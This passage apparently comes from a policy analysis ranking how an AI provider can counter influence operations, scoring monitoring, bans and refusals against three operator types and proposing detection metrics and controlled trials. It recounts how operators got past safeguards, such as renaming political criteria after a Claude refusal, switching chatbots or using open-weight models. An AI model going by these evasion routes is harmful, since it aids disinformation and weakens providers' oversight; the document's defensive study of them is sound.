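The state service's scores are based on the campaign against Takaichi, which went ahead without ChatGPT. Its only uplift is in foreign-language conversation, because skilled linguists are scarce. Its paperwork is very useful to investigators. One report in that case described a website as a "pro-Japan exhibition hall", a phrase OpenAI recognised from the logo of a site it had linked to Spamouflage in 2024. Iranian state-aligned operators were just as careless with Claude. According to Anthropic, they used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to hide but named their institutions and roles in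 their conversations.

The cases closest to the consultancy are the Malaysian election platform and the French advertising agency with about 70 fake news sites. The agency's sites looked independent but all ran from one deployment, which let Anthropic connect them to a single Claude account. Content production therefore scores 2 for learning. It scores only 1 for uplift because CopyCop did similar work with private models, though it published some of the models' errors.

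The small group's scores have the least evidence behind them, because the published cases include no clear example of a refusal stopping a beginner. The group's best alternative to a chatbot that refuses is another chatbot, and results from Quelle and colleagues suggest that several would write its posts. Staying in character for weeks is harder to move elsewhere, because the friends have nobody to set up a private model and any hosted service might notice them. They can manage the work in person, so they produce no reports for a service to find.

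These scores give monitoring the following values:

| Stage | State service | Consultancy | Small group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management and reporting | 4, watch first | 4, watch first | −2 |
| Interaction with the audience | 3, watch first | 3, watch first | 3, ban at once |
| Accounts and personas | 3, watch first | 3, watch first | 1 |
| Content production | 1 | 3, watch first | 1 |
| Planning and research | 1 | 0 | 0 |
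| Recovery after a takedown | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Placement and reach | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the consultancy's reports, for example, the calculation is 2 × 3 − 2 = 4. Reports rank first for the state service and the consultancy but last for the small group. Conversation is the only stage that scores well for all three. If each operator counts equally, conversation totals 9, accounts 7, reports 6 and content 5, and no other stage totals more than 1.

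Broad refusals score above zero only for the small group's conversations, where they score 1. If the provider made its model as strict as Claude was in the InfoOps Bench test, and this raised the share of content requests refused from 1 to 3, refusing content would be worth 1 against both the consultancy and the small group, and −2 against the state service. If a better-targeted model had a share of 2 and did almost no harm to honest users, refusing content would be worth 2 against the small group, which is more than monitoring its content is worth.

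### If open-weight models were just as good

To test the ranking, suppose open-weight models matched closed ones at every task. The state service and the consultancy could then replace everything they lost, so their uplift would fall to zero at every stage. Their monitoring scores wouldn't change, because learning was already at least as large as uplift at each stage. Broad refusals would have zero or negative value against both.

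The small group wouldn't be affected as long as it couldn't install the model. But if a website offered an equally good model without monitoring, the value of banning the group from conversations would fall from 3 to 1. So better open models weaken the case for refusals and quick bans much more than the case for watching.

The scores cover only requests that reach the provider, and equally good open-weight models would probably draw some operators away. Not everyone would leave, since the Chinese groups that used ChatGPT in June 2026 already had open-weight models available. If most did leave, monitoring the rest would still be the best use of a small team, but it would uncover fewer operations.

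Some of the ranking also depends on single judgements. If reports scored 2 for learning instead of 3, they would drop below accounts and conversations for both larger operators. If monitoring detected only a minority of automated conversations, their value would fall from 3 to 1. No provider has published the detection rates needed to check this.

### The resulting order

For a provider that expects a mixture of these operators, the scores support this order:

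1. Refuse requests that would be harmful from anyone, such as false voting information, forged documents and the impersonation of a real person to his friends.
2. Monitor accounts for automated conversations and for software that manages personas.
3. Look for internal reports, with strict limits on who may read them, and watch an account while it is still revealing new names.
4. Improve refusals of propaganda, but only as far as harmless political requests still get through.
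5. Leave general requests for planning, editing and code alone unless other evidence points to an operation.

The second and third items depend on the provider passing its findings to platforms and other providers. Sharing sometimes works between competitors. For example, Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after OpenAI told it about an operator who kept returning to ChatGPT.

Placement scores lowest only because an AI provider has little control over it. A social network using the same five questions would probably rank it near the top, so the EEAS can reasonably prioritize accounts, websites and money while an AI provider has different priorities.

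### The case for refusing anyway

A critic could accept every score and still object that refusals not only raise costs but also establish a norm, a shared expectation about what is acceptable. Goldstein and colleagues cite research arguing that norms have kept governments from using nuclear weapons, assassinating opponents and hiring mercenaries, even when doing so might have served their interests. They suggest that the marketing and public relations industries could likewise refuse to offer AI-run influence operations as a service. Several AI researchers have already tried something similar by signing an open letter against a colleague who trained a public model on posts from the message board 4chan and had it post more than 30,000 times in three days.

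A norm might well affect the consultancy, which has ordinary clients and employees who may not want to be associated with deception. It would probably have little effect on a police unit that calls its own work "cyber special operations". The published refusals show little sign of a moral effect. When Claude objected to the political criteria in the Central African operator's system for rating staff, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and carried on. But these cases leave out anyone who felt uneasy after a refusal and quietly stopped.

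The collective action problem strengthens the objection. The scores are based on the assumption that other companies' models are fixed, but those models depend on the companies' choices. If every provider did this calculation alone, each would find that its refusals achieved little because operators could go to a competitor. All of them might then relax their rules, which would leave the public worse off.

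If a strict model refuses most of the small group's content requests while other chatbots will help, the refusals are worth 3 × 1 − 2 = 1. If every service the group could use were equally strict, the group would have no AI substitute and the uplift would rise from 1 to 3. Honest users would also have no alternative, so the harm to them might rise from 2 to 3, but the refusals would then be worth 3 × 3 − 3 = 6. For the consultancy, the value would hardly change, because its programmer could run an open-weight model that is already public.

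The objection is therefore a reason for companies to share a minimum standard for refusals, mainly to deter people without technical skills, rather than for one provider to become much stricter alone. Compliance rates ranged from 9% to 91% in the InfoOps Bench test, so companies are far from any such standard. They could most easily agree on the first item in the list, because it inconveniences honest users so little.

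### How a provider could check its choice

One useful measure is how long banned operators take to return. A provider can record the date of each ban and, when it recognises the same operator again, the date the new account opened. It must also count the operators it never sees again. Suppose that six of ten banned operators return after 3, 5, 8, 20, 40 and 90 days, while four don't reappear. The median for the six is 14 days. For all ten it is 65 days, but that figure overstates the disruption if the missing four came back unnoticed or moved to another service. A rising return time could also mean that the provider has become worse at recognising returning operators.

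The share of cases first found by outsiders helps to check how well a company detects influence operations itself. Two of Anthropic's nine influence cases in September 2026 (22%) began with outside tips, one from the research group INPACT and the other, the Kenyan case, from OpenAI. Anthropic chose which cases to publish, so the true share may differ. A low share could mean that the company's own detection is good or that few outsiders are looking.

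A provider can better estimate its catch rate by starting with the operators outsiders discover. If journalists and platforms identify 20 operators who used its model, and the provider had already found 12 of them, its catch rate is roughly 60%. This estimate will be too high if outsiders tend to find the same careless operators as the provider does, but it still gives some indication of how many the provider missed.

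Successful appeals undercount wrongly banned users, because many people will just open an account with another company instead. A second team could review a random sample of bans without knowing what the first team decided. If it disagreed with 10 out of 200, the provider would have a starting estimate that 5% of bans are wrong. The sample should include enough translators, researchers and political campaigners to show whether they are wrongly banned more often than other users. To check for wrongful refusals, a provider can test each new model on the harmless claims in InfoOps Bench.

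None of these measures shows how much a safeguard hinders an operation. For that, a provider could hire teams to run one in an invented town, on a closed test network, with paid participants who know they are in a study. It would assign the teams at random to three conditions:

| Condition | Tools the team may use |
|---|---|
| A | The provider's model with its usual safeguards, and any other tool |
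| B | The same model without safeguards, and any other tool |
| C | Any tool except the provider's model |

Judges who don't know which condition each team worked under would rate the results, and the provider would record each team's hours, costs and mistakes. The gap between B and C measures the uplift at each stage, and the gap between A and B measures how much of that uplift the safeguards remove. The A–B gap can't be much larger than the B–C gap, because a team in A can always work the way a team in C does.

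Such trials need many teams. By a common rule of thumb, each condition needs about 16 × (s/d)² teams, where s is the typical variation between teams and d is the difference the provider wants to detect. If teams vary by 10 hours and the provider wants to detect a 5-hour delay, it needs 64 teams per condition, or 192 in all. It could use fewer teams by testing short tasks, such as setting up ten personas or answering 50 angry residents, and having each team do similar tasks under different conditions.

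The provider should include teams with and without programmers, because the ranking depends heavily on who can run a private model. If the teams without programmers lost many hours to refusals, the scores above would be too low, and refusals of propaganda should move up the list.
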